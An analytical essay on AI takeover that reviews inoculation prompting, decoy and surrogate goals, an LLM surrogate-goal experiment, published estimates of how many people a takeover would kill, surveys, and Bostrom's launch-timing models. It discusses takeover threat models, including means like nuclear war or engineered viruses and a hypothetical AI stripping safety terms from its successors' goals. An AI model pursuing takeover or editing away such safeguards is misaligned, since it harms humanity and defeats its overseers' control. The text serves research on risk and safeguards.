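One possible safeguard is inoculation prompting, which Daniel Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025. In one test, they trained a model on examples that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction telling the model that it always spoke Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training changed the model's general habits less. Developers could similarly tell a model to misbehave during training so that the misbehaviour does not become part of its character. However, a 2026 study by Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that instructions similar to the one used in training may still bring out the unwanted trait.

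### Keeping an AI far from the worst goals

Yudkowsky calls an AI a hyperexistential risk if its actions would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes that developers avoid such AIs and any design that a small error could turn into one. An AI that pursues human values is dangerously close to one that pursues their opposite. It is also open to extortion, because the most effective threat against it would be to bring about the worst outcome according to those values.

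One apparent solution is to add a decoy. Developers could give the AI the goal

U = V + W,

where W treats the existence of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it as the worst thing that could happen. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which would be no worse than paperclips.

Yudkowsky thinks the simple version would fail. Nobody would write that string unless the AI cared about it, so a clever AI would see that W was the only source of the danger and remove W from its successors' goals. Choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway might fix this, provided W gave the AI a reason to spend only a little effort on preventing it.

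He prefers to build an early AI that does limited tasks and never to give it a full description of human values. The AI would avoid any large effect its operators had not approved. If people labelled examples for it, they would mark both death and fates worse than death simply as "bad", so that its goals would not single out the worst outcomes. In the OpenAI incident, by contrast, the raters' instructions singled out one kind of text as especially bad.

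Developers can't use the same approach against extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. The approach would also be hard to apply fully to language models, which learn what people dread from what people write. Developers can't easily prevent a model from learning this, though they might still keep it out of the model's goals.

Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler, safer fallback goal that would take over if its main goal failed certain checks. They warn against using the reduction of suffering as the fallback, because rival AIs could then create suffering to control that AI.

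### Surrogate goals

Threats need a different remedy, because the danger comes from what the other side does. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that its owner doesn't really care about, so that anyone making threats has a harmless target. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named and developed the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

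Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob tells his negotiating AI to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat would cost her no more and be no less likely to succeed, but if Bob's AI refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

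In the threat game above, where four-fifths of targets refuse, a target loses 26 units on average, 24 of them from threats that are carried out. If every threat were aimed at a surrogate goal, the average loss would fall to 2, and no minds would suffer. The threatener would do as well as before, so it would have no reason to object.

The plan works only if the threatener believes that the AI cares as much about the harmless target as the real one. Even then, the threatener would have no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so the AI might need to be slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually have private information, so a threatener may not know how attractive each threat is and may choose the real target to be safe.

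Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared four methods:

- an instruction explaining the surrogate goal
- fine-tuning the model to answer both threats in the same way
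- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat and then responds to the rewritten version
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step

The three steps took place in separate conversations, so that the model made its decision without being told that the original threat was harmless. That information might have made it less likely to give in. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did much better than a simple instruction. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects, since the model handled everything else normally.

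The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the experiments involved AIs that still follow instructions. After a takeover, developers could no longer give an AI a surrogate goal, though a misaligned AI might adopt one to protect what it valued.

In recent work, the Center treats surrogate goals as one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Its 2026 studies examine why a rational AI might still decline such a change. The AI might want to look aggressive, the parties might disagree about which improvement to adopt, or the change might encourage one side to demand more. The Center also worries that early decisions in AI development could make it impossible to adopt these methods later.

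## How likely each outcome is, by published estimates

Few people have estimated how much suffering would follow a takeover, but several have estimated how many humans would die. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research give the most detailed figures. He guesses that a takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction and would, on average, kill about half of the people now alive. He calls the notes low-effort, but he gives a number for each step, so readers can change any they disagree with and recalculate the result.

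### Greenblatt's model

1. The AIs have at least a small motive to spare people, whether their own or supplied by outsiders, with a probability of 85 per cent.
2. Such a motive fails to prevent mass death from industrial growth about 20 per cent of the time, or 15 per cent after allowing for AIs that care strongly.
3. The chance that a motive exists and is sufficient is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent. That leaves a 28 per cent chance that industry kills a high fraction of people, which he lowers to about 25 per cent because some AIs may not want to grow quickly.
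4. Within that 25 per cent, he puts extinction at 15 per cent.
5. AIs that specifically want people dead add a 4 per cent chance of extinction.
6. If industry does not cause extinction, the takeover itself has a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25.

Greenblatt guessed the 15 per cent in step 4 separately from the 15 per cent in step 2. But it equals the chance that the AIs have no motive at all to spare people, in which case he thinks everyone would die. The figures are therefore consistent with everyone dying if the AIs have no such motive, and many people dying but some surviving if the motive proves too weak, though he doesn't state this.

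Expected deaths take one more step. Greenblatt thinks industry would kill about 30 per cent of people on average. Extinction accounts for 15 points of this, other futures with very high death tolls for about 7, and futures with lower tolls for another 7 or so. The takeover itself would kill about 25 per cent. If AIs that want people dead kill another 7 per cent on average (an assumption based on his 8 per cent chance of many deaths), and the three causes are independent, the share of people who survive is

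0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 49 per cent.

Greenblatt reaches nearly the same result with a different calculation. He puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent and expects 35 per cent of people to die in the other 75 per cent of futures, which gives an expected death toll of 51 per cent of people. He also notes that some survivors might suffer a fate as bad as death or worse, so the remaining 49 per cent is not an estimate of how many people would be all right.

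### Changing the inputs

On the simple reading, the chance of extinction is

E = 1 − m(1 − t)(1 − a),

where *m* is the chance that the AIs have some motive to spare people, *t* is the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction, and *a* is the chance that AIs cause it because they want people dead. The expected share of people who die is

D = 1 − 0.82m × (1 − k) × 0.93,

where *k* is the average share that the takeover kills. The 0.82 is the share of people who survive industrial growth when the AIs have a motive, which is Greenblatt's 70 per cent divided by 0.85.

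| Inputs | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's (m = 85%, t = 5%, a = 4%, k = 25%) | 22% | 51% |
| Even odds of a motive (m = 50%) | 54% | 71% |
| Sceptic's higher figure (m = 15%) | 86% | 91% |
| Sceptic's lower figure (m = 10%) | 91% | 94% |
| Greenblatt's motive, but a deadlier takeover (t = 25%, k = 50%) | 39% | 68% |

The sceptic, a commenter on the notes, shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions but puts the chance that AIs would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter assigns about 1 per cent to the AI's own preferences, 1 per cent to trade with branches of history where humans kept control, and 5 to 10 per cent to dealings with aliens. Using this estimate of the chance that AIs would care, and changing nothing else, raises the chance of extinction from 22 per cent to about 90 per cent.

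The result is much less sensitive to how violent the takeover is. One commenter expects a deadlier takeover than Greenblatt does because an AI could start a nuclear war and rebuild with whatever robots and factories survived. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill fewer than a quarter of people, and the commenter accepted that his figures were out of date. Others think an AI would use an engineered virus, which could kill far more. The last row assumes a takeover that kills half of humanity on average, and the chance of extinction is still below 40 per cent.

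The 85 per cent estimate therefore needs the most scrutiny. In later comments, Greenblatt gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough, without any outside incentive, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, and a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 per cent, close to his original figure.

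But the 75 per cent applies only if the AIs care about trade with distant parties and nobody offers them more to do something else with people. If both conditions held two-thirds of the time (an invented figure), *m* would fall to about 68 per cent and the chance of extinction would rise to 38 per cent. The two motives may also be correlated. Greenblatt agrees that he would expect less from both AI kindness and trade if humans turned out, on reflection, not to care about rescuing other humans.

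He has since become somewhat more pessimistic. He now gives about a 35 per cent chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity or do something equally bad to them. He still gives about a 25 per cent chance of something that is effectively extinction. Uncertainty about what should count as extinction explains much of the change.

### Other estimates

In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at "more like 50% than 99%". He has elsewhere estimated a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance of a takeover that kills most people, which implies a 50 per cent chance of that outcome if a takeover happens. He regards these numbers as rough impressions, and says he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after.

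In another comment in that discussion, the commenter, apparently Greenblatt, estimated a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover. If that happened, the commenter put the chance that they would kill everyone at two-thirds, which makes extinction after a takeover about 33 per cent likely. A later edit lowered the estimates to a 40 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than half of people and a 20 per cent chance that they would kill more than 99 per cent. The estimates did not count people as killed if the AI preserved their brains and later revived them.

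Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic, though Soares was unsure whether he was more than 90 per cent confident that people would die. He also says humanity might get a small future, perhaps on an asteroid converted into a computer.

A writer's estimate of the chance of takeover can differ widely from their estimate of what would follow. One essayist gives extinction from misalignment a 2.6 per cent chance, because developers would first have to fail at several earlier stages. The essayist puts the chance at 80 per cent if developers build a superintelligence, fail to align it and have no near-disaster that makes people stop. Shlegeris is far more worried about takeover, giving it about a 35 per cent chance in the next ten years, but he mostly agrees with Greenblatt about the deaths that would follow. Combining their estimates gives about a 9 per cent chance of extinction from a takeover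 in that period.

In 2026, another critic of Greenblatt's notes gave a 29 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone or keep only a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, an 8 per cent chance that it would kill between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it would kill fewer than 1 per cent. Yet the critic put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 per cent.

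These numbers fit together if the 63 per cent consists almost entirely of futures without a takeover. The critic doesn't say so, but the arithmetic supports it. That would make a takeover about 37 per cent likely. If the partial killings claimed half of humanity on average, expected deaths after a takeover would be

(29 + 0.5 × 8) / 37 ≈ 89 per cent.

At most about 5 of the 63 points could be takeovers that killed few people, even if the partial killings left almost no survivors, because a larger share would bring the figure below 89 per cent. The table uses the 37 per cent to convert the critic's estimates into chances after a takeover.

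| Estimate, given a takeover | Extinction | Average share who die |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 25% | 50% |
| Christiano | not given | about 50% |
| Apparently Greenblatt, 2023, before the edit | 33% | not given |
| The 2026 critic (inferred) | 78%, including a tiny captive remnant | 89% |
| Soares | around 90% | not given |

The estimates in the table use different definitions. Greenblatt counts drastic changes that people did not agree to as death, which raises his figures. The critic groups outcomes where a few people survive as captives with extinction, which raises the first figure but barely affects expected deaths.

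### Whether outcomes fall at the extremes

The 2026 critic expects either few deaths or nearly total ones, and gives four arguments for this.

The first is that people would fight back desperately if the oceans were about to boil. Either they would stop the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. The critic sees few stable situations in which an AI kills billions and lets the rest live, since it would have to care enough about people to avoid exterminating them but not enough to avoid mass death.

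This seems right for an AI that starts destroying the planet while people can still hurt it. The argument is weaker if the AI is already secure, as in *AI 2027*, where people hand over control years before the factories threaten them. Survivors of a war would also matter less to such an AI, because it would have the resources to guard them.

Second, the critic argues that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of capacity, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres may follow. A hostile superintelligence might likewise do little damage until it overwhelmed the hospitals, power grids and factories that people rely on.

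These cases are good evidence for sudden increases but not for extinction. If a disease killed 0.5 per cent of a population with working hospitals and ten times as many without them, 95 per cent of people would still survive. For everyone to die, the AI would have to keep killing after the defences had failed, so the argument depends on the AI's goals.

The third argument is that a takeover is unlikely to kill only about half of humanity. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of those that kill someone kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that only some passengers survive. Similarly, the critic thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would leave about half of humanity dead. Electronics can also work in many climates that people could not survive, and a superintelligence might have the means to kill humanity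 many times over.

How wide a range of AI attacks would kill some people but not others depends on how much people differ in what they can survive. Suppose the severity of an attack could vary over ten orders of magnitude, each equally likely, and the severity needed to kill a person follows a bell curve on the same scale. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.3 orders of magnitude, attacks that kill between 1 and 99 per cent of people cover about 14 per cent of the range. If it is a full order of magnitude, they cover 47 per cent. The second figure may be closer for some kinds of attack, because humans don't all face the same impact as passengers in a plane crash do. They live in cities, on remote islands and in places that barely depend on a power grid. The second figure would not be closer for an attack that boiled the oceans, which would threaten everyone.

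An AI could also choose to let only some people survive. It might kill those who resisted it and spare the rest, or shelter as many as it could before the planet became uninhabitable. An AI able to kill everyone would not necessarily do so, just as countries have held large nuclear arsenals for decades without using them in war.

The critic's last argument is that a rogue AI may not be rational. The critic says that when current models defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious character. Such an AI might not calculate how few galaxies it would lose by sparing humanity. It might run a physics experiment that upends its worldview and makes it want to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

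This is a fair objection to estimates that rest on careful reasoning about tiny fractions of resources. But an irrational AI could also attack too early, lose interest or spare people for no good reason, which would make the outcomes more varied rather than more extreme. It would also need to stay competent long enough to take over the world. On balance, the critic's arguments make partial death tolls somewhat less likely, but the high estimate of extinction still depends on judging that few AIs would choose to spare people.

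### What surveys ask

Surveys cover many more people, but they rarely separate extinction from disempowerment. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 per cent. The median was 10 per cent when the question was limited to such outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, although that version covers only some of the futures in the first.

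A respondent who answered 5 per cent might expect such an outcome to kill everyone or no one. A February 2026 survey of 59 people at a meeting on existential risk also combined extinction and disempowerment. The median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. If all of those outcomes were AI takeovers, the median would imply about a 6 per cent chance of extinction on Greenblatt's figures and about 20 per cent on the 2026 critic's.

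The respondents' comments show how differently they read the question. One put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence after humans as we know them were gone. A third thought extinction quite likely once people had ceded control. The median is also weak evidence of expert opinion in general, because the organisers invited people who already worked on these risks.

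Public figures' guesses at "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, are no easier to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, around 20 from Elon Musk and 99.99 from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

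The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction separately in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, defining it as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38 per cent. Individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, even without the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers and the seven people who answered zero.

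We would also need to know how likely each forecaster thought a takeover was to work out from those answers how likely people would be to survive one. Someone who gave extinction a 3 per cent chance might think a takeover is 4 per cent likely and would usually kill everyone, or that it is 30 per cent likely and humanity would survive nine times out of ten.

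## How survival changes the expected-value case

The case for preventing a takeover depends on how likely one is and how much the world would lose. How much survival changes that case depends on whose lives we count. A person-affecting view counts only people who are alive now. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later, who could be far more numerous if civilisation spread to other stars.

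### Counting people alive now

Suppose a takeover is 20 per cent likely, close to Christiano's 22. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

0.2 × 8 billion × d,

where *d* is the average share of people that a takeover kills. The table uses Greenblatt's estimate of *d*, the 2026 critic's, and the assumption that everyone dies.

| Share of people who die | Expected deaths | Average lives saved by cutting the chance of takeover from 20 to 19 per cent |
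|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 million | 40 million |
| 89% | 1.4 billion | 71 million |
| 100% | 1.6 billion | 80 million |

If Greenblatt is right, expected deaths are half what they would be if a takeover killed everyone. That is a modest change compared with the disagreement over whether a takeover will happen. If the chance of a takeover is only 2 per cent, expected deaths are 160 million even if a takeover would kill everyone, a fifth of the figure in the top row.

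The table also leaves out any harm to survivors. If life under AI rule were worth half as much to them as life under human control, a takeover that killed half of humanity would do three-quarters of the harm of one that killed everyone.

### The last one per cent

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two than between the last two. On a person-affecting count they are right, because 99 times as many people die in the step from peace to 99 per cent as in the step from 99 to 100 per cent.

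Parfit thought that going from 99% of people dead to everyone dead was much worse than going from peace to 99% dead. The surviving 1% could eventually rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last survivors would prevent nearly all the history that people might ever have.

This argument fails after a takeover because the survivors would not control the future. Eighty million people living by the AIs' permission could not settle the galaxy if the AIs had already claimed it. From an impersonal point of view, most of the loss therefore occurs when humans lose control, even if nobody dies.

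### Counting the whole future

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that each year's delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of lives worth living. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total welfare as possible, should put safety ahead of speed. At Ord's rate of loss from delay, cutting the chance of losing the whole cosmic endowment by one percentage point would justify waiting about 50 million years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than from delay.

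The same scale makes people's survival after a takeover nearly irrelevant to the total. Let a future under human control be worth 1 and an empty universe 0. Let *a* be the value of a future in which AIs use everything, and *s* the share of the endowment that they leave to people. If people use their share as well as they would have used the whole, a takeover leads to a future worth

V = a(1 − s) + s.

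The table supposes that the AIs leave people a billionth, about a trillion stars, and uses three invented values of *a*.

| Outcome | AI-run future worth nothing | AI-run future worth a quarter as much as ours | AI-run future somewhat worse than nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AIs rule and people survive | 0.000000001 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| AIs rule and nobody survives | 0 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
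| Empty universe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss from a 20% chance of takeover | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Sparing people adds *s*(1 − *a*) to the total, or about a billionth in each column. The total depends far more on what the AIs do with everything else.

These figures assume that value grows in proportion to resources, which many people would reject. Each doubling of energy use beyond today's level might instead add the same amount of value. The Sun's whole output is about 44 doublings above today's use, and the output of the entire endowment is about 114 doublings above it, so survivors who kept the Sun would have 39 per cent of the value of a universe under human control. Someone who mainly wants humanity to continue, with its families and languages, might give survival on Earth even more weight.

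### What an AI-run future would be worth

Christiano wrote in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018) that a universe run by AIs could be good either because the AIs want what people want or because they flourish in their own way and people have reason to be glad for them. He guessed that such flourishing would recover about a quarter of the value that people lose by building unaligned AI, but said that more thought could take the figure down to zero or above 90 per cent.

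Paul Christiano rejects the idea that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those AIs do. He thinks the idea comes from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. A company that spread through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit might have no moral value.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, questions the common assumption that a future controlled by unaligned AIs would be nearly worthless. The essayist suspects that this assumption comes from the stereotype of an AI that wants only paperclips, and cites an informal Twitter poll as evidence of the stereotype's influence. Even if the suspicion is right, it shows only that people may have a poor reason for their low estimates.

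Yudkowsky and Soares give other reasons in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They are responding to people like the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and succeeded us. They argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They also care about alien ways of life, but think most possible minds don't. An AI that didn't care about them would use up the resources that other civilisations needed.

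Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone, tears apart the stars that young alien civilisations orbit, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are complex, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch them.

Soares's parable shows that intelligence and complexity are not enough to make a future good, but not how often an AI would choose something so empty. The AI in the parable needs no conscious workers, whereas one that did might create a great deal of happiness or misery.

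People's survival could be evidence about the rest of the universe. An AI that spared people out of kindness might also be kind to the minds it created, so *a* would probably be higher in futures where people survived for that reason. If the AI spared them only as part of a trade with a distant civilisation, their survival would be little evidence of its own values. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare might spare people on Earth while creating something terrible everywhere else.

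A future under human control might also fall far short of the best possible one. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people concerned with the long term pay too little attention to this possibility. They separate the chance that civilisation survives from how well it does if it survives. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a surviving civilisation achieves 10 per cent of its potential, failure to survive loses an expected 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the best possible value. Failure to flourish loses 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

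This weakens the case for giving takeover priority over everything else. If a human-run future would achieve 10 per cent of the best possible value and an AI-run one a quarter of that, removing a 20 per cent chance of takeover would gain

0.2 × (0.10 − 0.025) = 0.015.

Raising the value of the human-run future from 10 to 12 per cent would gain 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, which is slightly more. Which is the better goal also depends on how easy each would be to achieve, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

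### Takeover and pandemics

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no successor on Earth, at least until another intelligent species evolved. The stars would stay empty unless alien civilisations reached them. On the impersonal count in the table, a 20 per cent chance of such a pandemic therefore loses 0.2, regardless of how one values AIs. After a takeover, by contrast, AIs would use the stars, and they might keep aliens from using them.

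A takeover is therefore less bad than a pandemic that kills everyone if *a* is positive, and worse if *a* is negative. The order can differ on a person-affecting view, because a takeover that spares half of humanity kills half as many people as the pandemic, even if the AIs later cause suffering across the galaxies.

A small chance of an s-risk could make *a* negative. Suppose 99 per cent of takeovers lead to a worthless universe and 1 per cent lead to one that is *D* times as bad as a human-run future is good. Then *a* is −0.01*D*. If *D* is 10, cutting the chance of takeover from 20 to 19 per cent gains 0.011. Halving the chance that a takeover leads to the bad universe, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, gains 0.2 × 0.005 × 10, or 0.01, almost as much.

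If *D* is 100, cutting the chance of takeover by one point gains 0.02 and halving the risk of the worst outcome gains 0.1. Someone who gives suffering that much weight could reasonably spend more effort on keeping a misaligned AI from having the worst goals than on preventing takeover. These results depend on *D* and on the 1 per cent, and nobody knows how to measure either.

### Whether a survivable takeover justifies haste

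In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people now alive and asks when they would benefit from superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching a superintelligence that has a chance *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy, compared with never launching one, if

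(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. In a passage near the end, Bostrom adds that people might tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, "plausibly as high as 100%", because not everyone would necessarily die.

Whether that is right depends on how long the survivors would live. If a takeover kills a share *d* of people and the rest live another *L* years, the condition becomes

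(1 − x) × 1,400 + x(1 − d)L > 40.

If takeover is certain, building the AI is worthwhile only if people live longer on average than they would have without it. If half of humanity died, each survivor would need more than 80 more years, twice the 40 that people can expect now. An AI that left people alone on Earth would not provide that, though one that shared its medicine might. If the survivors lived only the usual 40 years, the highest acceptable chance of takeover would rise only from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent.

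The effect is larger when people can wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where *p*₀ is the chance of dying in a catastrophe if launch happens now and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the number in square brackets is less than 1, waiting doesn't help. The table applies the model to a takeover that has a 50 per cent chance of happening now, with the chance falling by 5 per cent of its value each year.

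| Share of people a takeover kills | Best wait if survivors live 1,400 years | Best wait if survivors live 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 8.5 years |
| 89% | 6.5 years | 8.7 years |
| 100% | 8.8 years | 8.8 years |

The possibility of surviving a takeover is therefore a strong reason to hurry only if the AIs would also give people very long lives. AIs might have enough goodwill to keep people alive but not enough to extend their lives, although the medicine would take few of their resources.

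The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If a takeover would kill everyone, someone who expects to live another 70 years would want to wait about 17 years, while someone with eight years left would want to launch at once. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include many sick and old people, favours an earlier launch. Giving less weight to distant years generally favours a later one, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now.

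His more detailed models usually favour reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers would learn most from studying the finished system. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, computing power might accumulate during the pause and make progress explosive when it ended.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a benefit of the same build-up. A laboratory that resumes with more computing power passes through later, more dangerous levels of capability faster, so it is exposed to each for less time. A pause lowers overall risk if this reduction in risk exceeds the risk of running the current model while waiting. In the paper's example, the two are equal for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and a later pause raises overall risk. This comparison counts only exposure time, so a later pause could still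 be worthwhile if researchers learned enough from it. The benefit could also disappear if moving faster raises the danger more than proportionally.

An impersonal count, which includes future people, can justify a much longer wait, but waiting still carries risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of launching against the risk that some other catastrophe strikes first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by more than the yearly risk from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who valued only their own survival would accept a higher risk.

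### Replies to Bostrom

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, many readers objected that the paper left out future generations. Habryka wrote that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. He was also confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, though nobody alive would lose a year of life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and that working out what one moral view implies is useful even if that view isn't the whole truth.

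Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. That fits Parfit's guess about most people, but the study is about how people rank disasters, not whether they would risk extinction for a longer life.

Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. Häggström makes a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!* and adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

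Another criticism rests on comparing two offers. The first carries a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. The second kills 97 per cent of people for certain and gives the rest 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same under both, and Parfit would insist that the second has the advantage of leaving people to carry on. Almost everyone would still find it monstrous. Bostrom answered that his simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

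The commenter cousin_it noted that the choice between long life and death omits fates worse than death, such as inescapable servitude. Suppose one takeover in ten trapped everyone in lives of 1,400 years, each year as bad as a good year is good, and the other nine killed everyone. The highest tolerable chance of takeover would fall from 97 to 88 per cent. If every takeover trapped everyone in such lives, it would fall to 49 per cent.

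### Whether the answer should change anyone's actions

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about survival should change few people's actions. On typical views, he writes, it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people, or whether it is 10 or 90 per cent likely to cause extinction, because people would lose power in any case and the future would probably be much worse. Christiano agrees in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He finds a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of billions of deaths unacceptable, and he cares a great deal about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation.

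For anyone who counts the whole future, the chance that people survive a takeover changes the expected loss little. For someone who counts only present lives, raising the chance of being killed after a takeover from 25 to 90 per cent multiplies the expected deaths by 3.6, which could matter in choosing between causes. The chance of survival matters most for decisions about speed. A government that expected most people to survive a takeover might fear a rival country more than its own AI, and race harder as a result.

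Shulman's objection to the phrase "everyone dies" gives another reason to ask whether people would survive a takeover, since most listeners will apply the phrase to themselves and their families. If the chance of takeover is 20 per cent, a listener's own chance of being killed is 10 per cent on Greenblatt's estimate and 20 per cent if everyone dies. Either risk would alarm most people, but someone with a gravely ill parent might accept the lower one for faster medical progress and refuse the higher one.

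Shulman also pointed to a conflict of interest. Soares cares much more about the cosmic endowment than most of his audience does, and the claim that their families would die makes them more likely to support the policy he favours. Shulman thought Soares should therefore check the claim as carefully as he would if it hurt his case.

Soares answered that he hadn't thought deeply about the survivors because he mainly wanted to make the future of the universe wonderful. He considered it minor by comparison whether people ended up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or dead. He accepted that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. Shulman replied that AIs could spare people without imposing either restriction, while giving up little.

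Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote in their book's supplement that the lives of people now alive and the fate of the future both matter, and that backing off from superintelligence protects both. Bostrom's basic model partly supports their position if the risk is as high as they believe. With a 95 per cent chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and the same 5 per cent yearly improvement in safety, the best wait for people already alive is about 21 years. Yudkowsky and Soares would want to wait much longer, which the model would support only if safety research progressed more slowly.
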